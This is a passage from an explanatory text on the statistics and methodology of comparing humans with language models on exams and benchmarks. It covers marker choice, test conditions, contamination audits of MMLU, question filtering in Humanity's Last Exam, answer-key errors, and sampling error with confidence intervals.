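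Fan and colleagues refined the marking instructions by testing them on answers from models, and the resulting scores agreed less well with legal experts' judgement for human answers than for model answers. Separate instructions for human answers would have held people and models to different standards. Another problem was that the questions came from 116 courses, far more than any student takes.

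Declining to make the comparison was reasonable, because the choice of marker greatly affected even how models compared with each other. With GPT-4o as the only marker, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.2 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 78.1. Fan and colleagues' main results use the lowest of three models' marks for each answer. On that measure, Gemini scored 67.4 and lost first place, while GPT-5 scored 70.2. A similar effect could easily create or hide a gap between people and models. The conditions probably favoured the models here, but how much is unclear. Blind marking by trained examiners, as in the mock Thai bar exam, would solve the marking problem but not the difference in time.

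Fan and colleagues tested two people on 30 multiple-choice questions about Swiss law. A bachelor-level law student got 60% right and a doctoral-level jurist got 80%. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that legal training helps a great deal and that advanced expertise beats the reasoning models of the time on these questions, but with one person at each level, the evidence is very tentative. They also do not say how long the two test-takers had or whether they could look up the law, which would matter a lot on questions about statutes.

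### When equal conditions are unfair

Firestone shows why giving people and models identical test conditions can be a mistake. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards may give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving the rodents money too would make the conditions equal, but the experiment would be useless because money doesn't reward rodents.

Firestone recommends three approaches: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. Limiting people can make a machine's mistakes look less strange. Some image-recognition systems label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but these systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, people agreed with the machines more often than chance.

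Adapting the task is often the better choice for exams. People can write notes in the margin, while a model may need to write out its reasoning before it answers. Banning both would treat people and models equally but would show little about their knowledge of law or medicine. Lampinen adapted the grammar task by giving the models a few examples in the prompt instead of the full training session that people had.

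A model's defenders could blame every failure on the test conditions. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was much better evidence of a real difference from humans than a failure to speak would have been. Similarly, a low exam score is better evidence that a model lacks knowledge if the model had clear instructions, examples and enough tokens to reason.

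### Matched conditions or each side at its best

Researchers can test people and models under conditions that are as similar as possible, or let each work in the way that suits them best. For example, a tax adviser and a model could take the same exam twice.

| | No reference material, short limit | Reference material and ample time |
|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 62% | 88% |
| Model | 78% | 90% |

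The model leads by 16 points when both work under matched conditions without reference material. This supports the claim that it can recall and apply more tax law unaided, although "short" still has to be measured in minutes for the adviser and tokens for the model. The lead shrinks to two points when each works under its best conditions, and that figure is more useful to someone deciding whose advice to take.

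Comparing figures from different columns can put either the model or the adviser ahead. The model appears to trail the adviser by ten points if only the adviser can look things up, and to lead by 28 points if only the model can. Neither figure measures the difference in their knowledge of tax law or in the quality of their advice.

Testing each side at its best is harder, because researchers can rarely be sure they have found the best conditions. In practice, they can keep adding time for people and tokens for the model until scores stop rising. In *Soohak*, neither side reached that point. The best team left 41 problems unattempted, and the open models tested with larger token limits were still improving on the hardest problems. Cost also matters more in this kind of comparison. An afternoon of a tax adviser's time may be worth paying for if it adds 26 points, but probably not if the model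 could give the client a slightly better answer in minutes.

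## Unequal familiarity with the questions

Even with the same time limit, instructions and marker, people and models are rarely equally prepared for an exam. Either may already know the exact questions, the topics they cover, or the style of the exam.

Models are usually more familiar than human test-takers with the exact questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Popular benchmarks have been online with their answers for years, so a model may have read them many times, while members of a recruited panel normally see them for the first time. Some exam candidates have the same advantage, such as those who revise on the websites where Keppler and colleagues found their security questions. Familiarity with the exact questions distorts scores the most because an exam only samples a syllabus, and someone who has seen the sample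 can get full marks while knowing little of the rest.

Familiarity with the topic can favour either models or people. Models are trained on text about almost every topic in an encyclopedia, while people may know more about their own work, local life or last night's television.

A question style favours test-takers who have practised it, usually exam cohorts and models. Models may do even better on questions that another model helped to write, like those in CyberMetric. Practising a format can raise scores while teaching little about the subject. In a preliminary test reported in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored 81.1% on a set of general knowledge questions, and 100% after extra training on 129 others in the same format. The right answer in the test set was always option A, so the model could have got full marks just by learning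 to answer A. The researchers noticed this and retrained it on questions with the right answers in random positions.

### Looking for MMLU questions online

In March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reported three experiments auditing MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark, for contamination. The six models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

For the first experiment, the researchers took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They entered the first 150 characters of each question into a web search tool and collected the text snippets from the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the snippets contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. 71 of the questions, or 13.8%, met both conditions. The share ranged from 10.3% in the humanities to 18.1% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.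 Figures for single subjects are much less reliable because each is based on only nine questions. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six questions.

A match shows that the question and its answer are on the web, but not that a particular model trained on that page or remembers the answer. The search could also miss copies, such as ones that are worded differently or on pages the search tool doesn't cover, and the researchers treat 13.8% as a lower bound on the share of questions that are online.

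They also estimate that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points, but they did not measure this by comparing accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. They multiplied the models' accuracy (0.74) by the share of flagged questions (0.138) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. The result is at least plausible. If a model would have got 70% of the flagged questions right without having seen them, and now gets all of them right, its overall score rises by

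0.138 × (100 − 70) = 4.1 points

An effect of this size matters when a model and a human baseline have similar scores, as GPT-4 and MMLU's "expert" figure did in 2023. It is too small to explain GPT-4's large lead over the crowdworkers.

Another experiment tested whether the models remembered the questions. In one version, the researchers told the model which answer was right, hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to write it. In the other, they blanked out the longest word in the question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced the missing word exactly or at least half of the hidden option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

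Much of that figure may come from ordinary skill with language. A reader can fill the gap in "the French ____ of 1789" without having seen the question before. The researchers compare the models with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which ignores this skill because it assumes a word picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Reproducing a hidden wrong option word for word is better evidence of memory, because the rest of the question seldom determines that option, except in cases such as "none of the above". Five of the six models did this for 13% to 21% of the questions.

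The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* concludes that this model had stored the content of the questions without their wording. The marking program may instead have read all of the model's long written reasoning, which would match many options partly and none exactly. DeepSeek-R1 also got only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions right in the remaining experiment, barely better than guessing, so the program may have misread its answers.

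### Does rewording isolate memory?

That remaining experiment tested whether models depend on the wording of the questions. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrased version used different words but was meant to require the same knowledge. The "indirect reference" version also replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions. A test-taker who knows the subject should do about as well on all three versions, while one who remembers the original wording should do worse on the new ones.

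The models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The often-quoted drop of 7.0 points therefore refers to the indirect versions, while the drop on the paraphrases was 5.1 points. On the indirect versions, scores fell most in professional law and moral scenarios, by 19.8 points each, and least in history, by 2.1.

Indirect reference makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. "Who succeeded Margaret Thatcher as prime minister?" might become "Who succeeded the British prime minister who led the country during the Falklands War?", which requires two facts instead of one. Suppose a test-taker normally gets 61.5% right, understands the description 90% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. The new score would be

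0.9 × 61.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 57.9%

That is a loss of 3.6 points, about half of what the models lost, without any memory of the original question.

Paraphrased questions make a fairer test, but a careless paraphrase can change the right answer, for example when a legal question depends on one word. The paper does not describe any human check that the answers stayed the same. All six models received the same rewritten questions, so a flawed one could have lowered every model's score. The published scores are consistent with about sixteen questions per subject, so three flawed questions could lower a subject's average by as much as 19 points, nearly the whole drop in law.

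The link to contamination is also weak. The researchers left the questions from the web search out of this experiment, so nobody knows which of the reworded questions were online. They argue that the subjects with the biggest losses were also the most contaminated, but the high rates they cite are for accounting, philosophy and moral disputes. Neither professional law nor moral scenarios is on their list of the fifteen most contaminated subjects.

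The size of the loss is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%, which makes the loss 11.5 points. The discrepancy seems to come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their scores on the original questions, 58.8% and 52.9%, don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 96, while all the other models' scores do. Those two scores may come from a different set of questions, which could also explain why GPT-4o appears to gain 8.9 points from paraphrasing. The other four models lost an average of 9.6 points on the indirect versions.

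The best way to separate memory from added difficulty would be to give both versions to people who have seen neither, with half of them taking the original and half the reworded test. In an invented example:

| | Original questions | Reworded questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People new to the questions | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model | 80% | 71% | 9 points |

If rewording adds about as much difficulty for the model as for people, that difficulty accounts for five of the model's nine points. The other four could be due to memory. Without the first row, a reader would probably attribute all nine to memory. The audit had no such human control, so we cannot tell from its 7.0 points how much of the models' scores came from having seen the questions.

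### Old and new questions in a German study

*Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* tested people on both published and unpublished questions. Its 316 adult participants answered 36 multiple-choice general knowledge questions in German. Twelve came from a test published in 2013. The researchers wrote the other 24 and have deliberately kept them unpublished. They gave the same questions to Qwen3-1.7B after its extra training.

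| | 12 published questions | 24 unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63% | 65% |
| Representative German sample | 59% | not tested |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 60% |

The model scored 18 points higher than the participants on the published questions and 5 points lower on the new ones. People did about equally well on both sets, so difficulty alone does not explain the model's lower score on the new questions. It is therefore reasonable to suspect contamination, and the researchers say the pattern is consistent with it.

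The new questions may have been harder for the model in particular. Even when two sets are equally difficult for people, a small model's training data may cover the topics of one set more than the other. (A later section covers such differences between groups, known as differential item functioning.) Luck may also have contributed to the gap, because the published set is so short. If the model had scored 60% on that set as well, it would have got only two or three fewer questions right.

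The researchers conclude from the reversal that human knowledge still surpasses that of models on genuinely new problems, but a result in their appendix gives good reason to doubt this. Mistral-7B, a larger model from 2024 that received no extra training, answered 31 of the 36 questions (86.1%) correctly without help. Even if it got all 12 published questions right, it must also have got at least 19 of the 24 unpublished ones right (79%), compared with the participants' 65%.

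Qwen3-1.7B may well have beaten people on the published questions because it had been trained on them, but a model with more knowledge of the subject could win without that advantage. The study shows that a published test can give the wrong winner, at least for a weak model. Estimating how large the effect usually is would take more questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* suggests at least 100 to 200 per subject, written after the models' training ended and tried out on people first to match their difficulty.

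### Topics that models do not know

A model can also do badly on a new question because it knows little about the topic. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) collected 8,640 French questions from a quiz website, 30 on each of 288 topics, at three levels of difficulty (beginner, confirmed and expert). Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 small to medium-sized open models, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

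The models' knowledge differed from a typical quiz team's. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Their average accuracy was 69% in history and 46% in music.

To compare models with people, Mosolova and Seddah chose the six topics on which the models had done best and the six on which they had done worst. The best included city nicknames, Microsoft and Alan Turing. The worst included French cheeses, the tennis player John McEnroe and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. Five French speakers, all colleagues of the researchers, then answered questions on the twelve topics.

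The models outscored people on the first six topics but scored lower than people on the other six. On those difficult topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, at every level. This is somewhat intuitive, since someone who never watches tennis may still know that McEnroe was famous for shouting at umpires, and the beginner questions are meant for people with that sort of knowledge. A model trained on very little text about a topic may do as badly on the easy questions as on the hard ones.

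But the way the researchers chose the topics partly guarantees this result. Scores on a four-option test seldom fall far below 25%, so if a model's average for a topic is close to 25%, its scores at all three levels must be too, leaving hardly any room for a decline. Across all 288 topics, the models' accuracy did fall steadily, from 60% on beginner questions to 52% and then 48%. A reverse comparison, using the six topics that people find hardest, might show equally flat scores for people.

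Five colleagues are also too few to represent French speakers, and Mosolova and Seddah call the comparison a pilot. They have stronger evidence that the models lack certain facts. When Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, could search the web, its score rose from 47% to 79%.

The choice of topics can decide whether models or human test-takers score higher. Licensing exams offer some protection against this because examiners base the syllabus on what the profession needs and set it without looking at any model's scores. Benchmark makers are free to choose topics on other grounds, including models' scores.

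### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Some benchmark makers want a test that current models cannot pass, so they discard every question that a model answers correctly. This makes the test more useful for tracking later models, but unfit for comparing people with the models used to filter the questions.

Suppose a person and a model each get 70 of 100 questions right, and whether one gets a question right is independent of whether the other does.

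| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 21 | 9 | 30 |

Removing the 70 questions that the model got right leaves 30, on which the model scores 0% and the person still scores 70% (21 out of 30). The new test makes the person look far better, even though the two were equally good.

People and models tend to get some of the same questions wrong. If both had answered the same 60 questions correctly and the same 20 incorrectly, the person would have got only ten of the remaining 30 right, or 33%. The gap is smaller but equally misleading.

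The model may also score above 0% when it retakes the filtered test, because some of its failures were bad luck. At one extreme, it has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and it would score about 70% again. At the other, it always fails the same questions and would stay at zero. A low second score therefore shows that most of the failures were stable, but not that people would do better.

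### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first described the method, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

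Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers and the organisers then narrowed these down.

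On the finished exam, the four filter models named above scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that such low scores are "partially by design". The filter does not fully explain them, because models outside it also did badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. Either the questions were hard for any model of that generation, or these models had the same knowledge gaps as the filter models, or both.

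Later models have done much better. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had the top score, 48.4%. The questions are public, so the models' developers could have seen them, and contamination may have raised these scores. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this.

The low scores in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* show that the models of the time did badly on its questions, but not how large any gap between models and experts is. The paper says the scores highlight a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier". However, the filter removed questions that models had answered correctly, not questions that a panel of experts had answered correctly, and neither version of the paper reports how such a panel would score.

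### The human score of "around 90%"

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) nevertheless puts Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% next to the statement that human experts "score around 90% in their respective domains". The article gives no source for this figure, and neither version of the paper indicates that anyone measured it. It may be a mix-up with the 89.8% for MMLU, but this is a guess.

The reviewers did not provide a human score either. Phan and colleagues told them to expect to spend three to five minutes on each question. They had to check that the answer looked possible, but they did not have to solve a question if that would take more than five minutes. The contributors knew the answers to their own questions, but that does not show how well they would do on other people's.

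The closest thing to a test of people was an audit in which students from top American universities fully solved samples of the questions to find mistakes. Instead of a score, the organisers report how often experts disagreed with the official answers, with a final estimate of 15.4%. At that rate, similar experts would probably score no more than about 85%, even if they knew their subjects perfectly.

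A proper baseline would need experts to answer questions in their own field that they had not written, as in the biology tests described earlier. That would be expensive across more than a hundred subjects. The resulting score would also reflect a team rather than any one expert, since few people know both Biblical Hebrew pronunciation and hummingbird tendons, the topics of two sample questions.

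### Errors in the answer key

Disagreement with the answer key is a bigger problem on a test made of questions that models failed, because this selection favours questions whose keys are wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question stays in the test.

Suppose that contributors write 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 30 of them, or 3%. The models correctly answer 80% of the 970 sound questions, so 194 sound questions survive. Nearly all of the 30 faulty ones survive too, and their share of the test becomes

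30 / (194 + 30) = 13%

The filter has more than quadrupled the error rate without introducing any new errors. The 80% is close to the figure for Humanity's Last Exam, where about 19% of the logged attempts produced a question that passed. Human reviewers can remove faulty questions afterwards, but five minutes is little time to check a problem at the edge of a field. Contributors also had an incentive to write questions the models would get wrong, since the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper.

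The organisers asked the public to report errors after the release, checked each report with the question's author where appropriate, and ran the audit in two rounds, revising questions in between. (The two versions of the paper give different figures for the size of each round, 200 and 300 questions.) A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a higher disagreement rate of about 18%.

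A reviewer's disagreement with the official answer doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In the biology, chemistry and health review, the rate was 18% with several reviewers and a chance for the author to reply, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option listed, and outside reviewers sometimes rejected the official answer because they were looking for one that was correct without qualification.

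Errors in an answer key lower the scores of knowledgeable people and good models alike, so they need not favour either. They also limit the score that knowledge alone can earn. If 15% of the key's answers were wrong, a test-taker who knew everything would score about 85%. A model that scored 95% would have to give many of the key's wrong answers too, which would suggest that it had learned the key. Small differences between people and models near that limit would be very weak evidence of who knows more.

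### Choosing questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, also uses questions that some model had already got wrong. But the researchers then tested the questions on people and removed the ones that people tended to miss. Both steps favour people in the comparison.

The first step was much weaker than the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, because it required only that some model had answered the question wrong at some point. Most of the questions were still easy for the best models. On single attempts, the five best models outscored the people whose answers had helped to select the questions. The selection worked against the models, so it cannot explain their higher scores.

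A stricter filter could have reversed the outcome. In the invented table above, keeping only the 21 questions that the person got right and the model got wrong would give the person a score of 100% and the model 0%. Keeping only the 21 that the model got right and the person got wrong would give the model 100% and the person 0%. Benchmark makers could avoid this problem by testing people and models on a random sample of the questions before any filtering and publishing both scores. In the example, both would score 70%.

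## Small samples of people and questions

Testing people on a random sample of questions keeps anyone from choosing questions that favour the models or the human test-takers. The human average still depends partly on luck, because other people or other questions would have produced a different one.

### Two sources of chance

Researchers who study exams treat both the test-takers and the questions as samples. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, quote the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who traced this habit to work from 1955 on sampling "not only of persons, but of items". In the model that Brennan (2003) sets out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, each answer's score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the person, an effect of the question, and a residual. The residual covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a pump mechanic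 getting a question about pumps. If *P* people all answer the same *Q* questions, then

variance of the human average = person variance / *P* + item variance / *Q* + residual variance / (*P* × *Q*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people and new questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

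*DiagnosticIQ*, the test of industrial maintenance decisions, gives enough detail to estimate all three terms. Nine practitioners each answered the same 40 questions without looking anything up. They averaged 45%, with scores from 25% to 67.5%. The published scores imply a person variance of about 130 (in squared percentage points) and item and residual variances of about 1,200 each. The item variance could be anywhere from about 800 to 1,800, because the study gives only a coarse breakdown of question difficulty.

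With these values, the formula gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| People | 40 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Adding questions can't make up for having only three participants, because the number of questions does not appear in the first term. Three people answering 1,000 questions each give 3,000 answers and a standard error of 6.7 points. Thirty people answering 40 questions each give only 1,200 answers but a smaller standard error of 5.9 points.

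Three scores also give only a rough estimate of how much people vary, so the interval must be even wider. The usual correction uses 4.3 standard errors instead of two, which gives about 28 points on either side even with unlimited questions. Researchers cannot estimate the variation within a level of training at all when they test only one person at that level, as in LEXAM's comparison of a student and a jurist.

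In the first column, with only 40 questions, the standard error stays above 5 points however many people take part. All nine practitioners missed the same 12 questions. If the sample of 40 had happened to include three fewer such questions, the human average would have been about 50% instead of 45%.

For the actual study, the standard error is about 7 points, so the confidence interval for the 45% human baseline is roughly 31% to 59%. Narrower claims are more certain. If only these exact questions matter, the item term disappears. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. The person term disappears if the claim is only about the nine people tested. Most readers want to know about other practitioners and other questions, so they need both terms.

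### When many questions count as few

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. *DiagnosticIQ* derives 5,180 of its questions from 118 maintenance rules, or about 44 per rule, and a model that recognises a rule tends to get many of the questions based on it right. When the researchers treated each rule as a single observation, the confidence intervals for models became 3.2 times as wide, which is the width that about 500 independent questions would produce.

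The researchers put the effective number even lower, at about 130, based on a correlation of 0.9 between answers to questions from the same rule. That correlation looks too high, because it would mean that a model usually got all or none of a rule's questions right, which happened in only 7.3% of cases. By either figure, the benchmark is far less precise than one with 5,180 independent questions would be.

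The same thing happens on reading tests with several questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping the 9,622 questions of one such test by their 588 passages tripled the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that even the corrected standard error tends to be too small when there are only a few groups. If all the questions come from one textbook, the results can't show how scores would change with another.

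### How far 40 questions can separate a model from a person

The best of the 29 language models tested on *DiagnosticIQ*'s 40 questions got 32 right (80%), while the best person got 27 right (67.5%). A Wilson interval, a confidence interval designed for percentages, shows how precise the model's score is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 32 correct answers out of 40, the interval runs from 65% to 89.5%, which includes the best person's score.

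The textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from 67.6% to 92.4% and narrowly excludes it. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model got all 40 questions right, the textbook interval would have zero width, implying that the model could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

The best person's score is uncertain too, with a Wilson interval from 52% to 80%. The model is probably better than that person on questions like these, but 40 questions are too few to be confident.

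*DiagnosticIQ* tested each model against a fixed human score. For the human average, the test asks how likely a model would be to do at least this well if its true accuracy were exactly 45%. This probability is called a p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 5%. After a correction for testing 29 models, six were significantly above the human average, and none was significantly above the best person. (The study counts seven models above the best person's score. Any score above 67.5% should pass the test against the average, so the seventh probably tied with the best person.)

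This test accounts for the model's luck with the 40 questions but treats the human average of 45% as exact. That matters most for models that barely reach significance. A model that gets 28 questions right (70%) has a corrected p-value of about 0.04 against a fixed 45%. Including the 7-point standard error of the human average raises the p-value to about 0.18, which is no longer significant. The second calculation is somewhat too cautious because it treats the model and the people as if they had answered different questions. The best model is clearly above the human average in both calculations.

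### The best person in a bigger panel

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score in a panel is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average with three people, 1.5 with nine and 2.0 with 30. The table applies this to practitioners like those in *DiagnosticIQ*, whose scores had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

| Panel size | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score with an average of 45% |
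|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 56% |
| 9 | 1.49 | 64% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 71% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 80% |

"Better than the best human" means very little without the size of the panel. With three practitioners, about half of the 29 models would probably have beaten the best human, since the median model scored 55%. With 200, the best human would be expected to tie with the best model, even though the people in these imaginary panels are no more knowledgeable on average than those in the real one. The last row is the least reliable, because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

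The best human score is also partly due to luck. Based on the variances estimated above, about a fifth of the spread in the nine people's scores comes from the residual, which combines luck with how well the questions suited each person. The person who scored 67.5% would be expected to score about 63% on another 40 questions of the same difficulty. The top model also benefits from luck, because it was the best of 29. It would be fairer to choose the best person and the best model using one set of questions and compare them on another.

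### Four models and three doctors

*Performance of Large Language Models and Top-Decile Doctors* (Akinniranye and Akinniranye, 2025) tested four models and three doctors on 100 multiple-choice ophthalmology questions. The questions came from a textbook for the Duke Elder exam, a British prize exam for medical students. All three doctors had scored in the top 10% on the real exam within the past year.

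| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% |
| Gemini Pro | 86% |
| Perplexity | 85% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 80% |
| Doctor 2 | 78% |
| Doctor 3 | 75% |
| Doctor 1 | 74% |

Every model scored higher than every doctor. The models averaged 85.5% and the doctors 75.7%, but a test of the pooled groups gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Akinniranye and Akinniranye conclude that the two groups performed similarly.

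The pooled test can't support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.053 implies a confidence interval that runs from about zero to a 20-point lead for the models, so the data are compatible with no difference or a very large one. Showing that two groups are similar takes a different kind of test, such as a non-inferiority test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a gap they would consider unimportant.

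The p-value also depends on what counts as one observation. A standard t-test on the seven total scores gives about 0.02, so the published test probably used the 100 questions as its observations instead. If so, it tests whether these seven test-takers would show the same gap on new questions, whereas a test on the seven totals checks whether new doctors and new models would show the same gap on these questions. Neither test accounts for chance variation in both the test-takers and the questions.

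If the questions were the observations, the statistical test also ignored the fact that both groups answered the same questions. Suppose that questions the doctors found hard tended to be slightly harder for the models too, with a correlation of 0.3. Accounting for this correlation would lower the p-value from 0.053 to about 0.02.

Pooling the four chatbots' scores creates another problem, because the average doesn't describe any chatbot a person would use. Comparing each model with the doctors separately is more useful, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly higher than they did. But that result rests on three doctors. Their scores were unusually close together, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which in a sample of three is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1 to 13 points. The scores of another three high-scoring candidates could easily have been further apart,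 and one of them might have beaten some of the models.

Akinniranye and Akinniranye report that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, but they calculated that figure from the observed scores. If the true gap equaled the observed one, a test that gave p = 0.053 would reach significance only about half the time. At most, the pooled result shows that these four models scored about ten points higher on average than these three doctors, and that the published test could not quite rule out luck in the choice of questions.

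### Scoring the model on each person's questions

When people answer different questions, comparing their scores with a model's overall score can give the wrong winner. In an invented example, a model scores 90% on an easy block of questions and 70% on a hard block of the same length, for 80% overall. A different person answers each block.

| | Person's score | Model's overall score | Model's score on the same block |
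|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, easy block | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Ben, hard block | 76% | 80% | 70% |

Ana scored higher than the model's overall score and Ben scored lower, but on the questions each of them answered, Ana scored six points below the model and Ben scored six points above it.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (November 2026) gave each person 48 of its 174 questions. The best of the 73 people scored 95.7%, and the best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5% on the whole test. The person's 1.2-point lead could have come from an easy set of questions.

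The questions were harder than average, at least for models. When the researcher rescored the models on that person's questions, the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89.9%, and the person's lead grew to nearly six points. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K3 is missing from the published top three on this subset, so either its score fell below 87% or the researcher rescored only some of the models. If it was not rescored, the study has not shown that the person beat it on the same questions.

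Even a six-point lead is weak evidence on so few questions. The published percentages are consistent with 46 scored questions, 44 of which the person answered correctly, giving a Wilson interval of about 85% to 99%. This person was also the best of 73, so some luck is likely. The study had predicted that the most accurate test-taker would be a model and rejected that prediction because of this one person. It would be safer to conclude that one person may be as good as the best models, and to test that person again on new questions.

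The averages in this study are uncertain too. Only seven local students took part, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

### Repeated runs are not extra people

Researchers often average a model's score over several runs. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging over many runs can almost eliminate prediction noise but has no effect on data noise.

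Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating the test would not change the scores. But another 100 questions could easily change each score by five points, so the two-point difference is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

Miller calculates the benefit of repeated runs for a test whose questions are spread evenly in difficulty, from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. Further repetition can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, so after a few runs, adding new questions helps more.

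People cannot repeat a test in this way, because a second attempt would also measure their memory of the first. The residual in the human average therefore mixes lapses of attention with gaps in individual knowledge, and one sitting is not enough to tell them apart.

Treating 500 runs of a model as 500 test-takers would be a mistake. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), for example, compares 172 people with groups of 566 to 568 "participants" for each model. Variation among people reflects their different abilities, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that variation among runs reflects only the randomness of one model with one prompt. Hundreds of runs can make that model's average very precise, but they provide no information about other models, and the number of people and questions still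 limits the comparison.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how much scores vary with its wording or, for essays, with the choice of marker. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in tasks where models mark or classify texts.

### Many models against one baseline

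Testing many models gives chance more opportunities to produce a winner. If 29 models were all exactly as good as the average person, and their results were independent, the probability that at least one would appear significantly better at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95²⁹ = 77%

*DiagnosticIQ* used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 29 tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.0017. If the human average is fixed at 45%, a model has to answer at least 28 of 40 questions correctly to meet that threshold.

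Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg method are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, divides the significance level by 28 for the next smallest, and continues until a p-value misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false winners as Bonferroni and detects at least as many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false winners among the models declared better, which suits a first screening of many models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to all the comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

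A correction of this kind cannot fix a bad human baseline. If the nine practitioners happened to be weaker than most, the 45% baseline is too low in all 29 comparisons. The six significant results all rely on the same nine people, so they are not independent evidence that models beat practitioners.

### Comparing answers question by question

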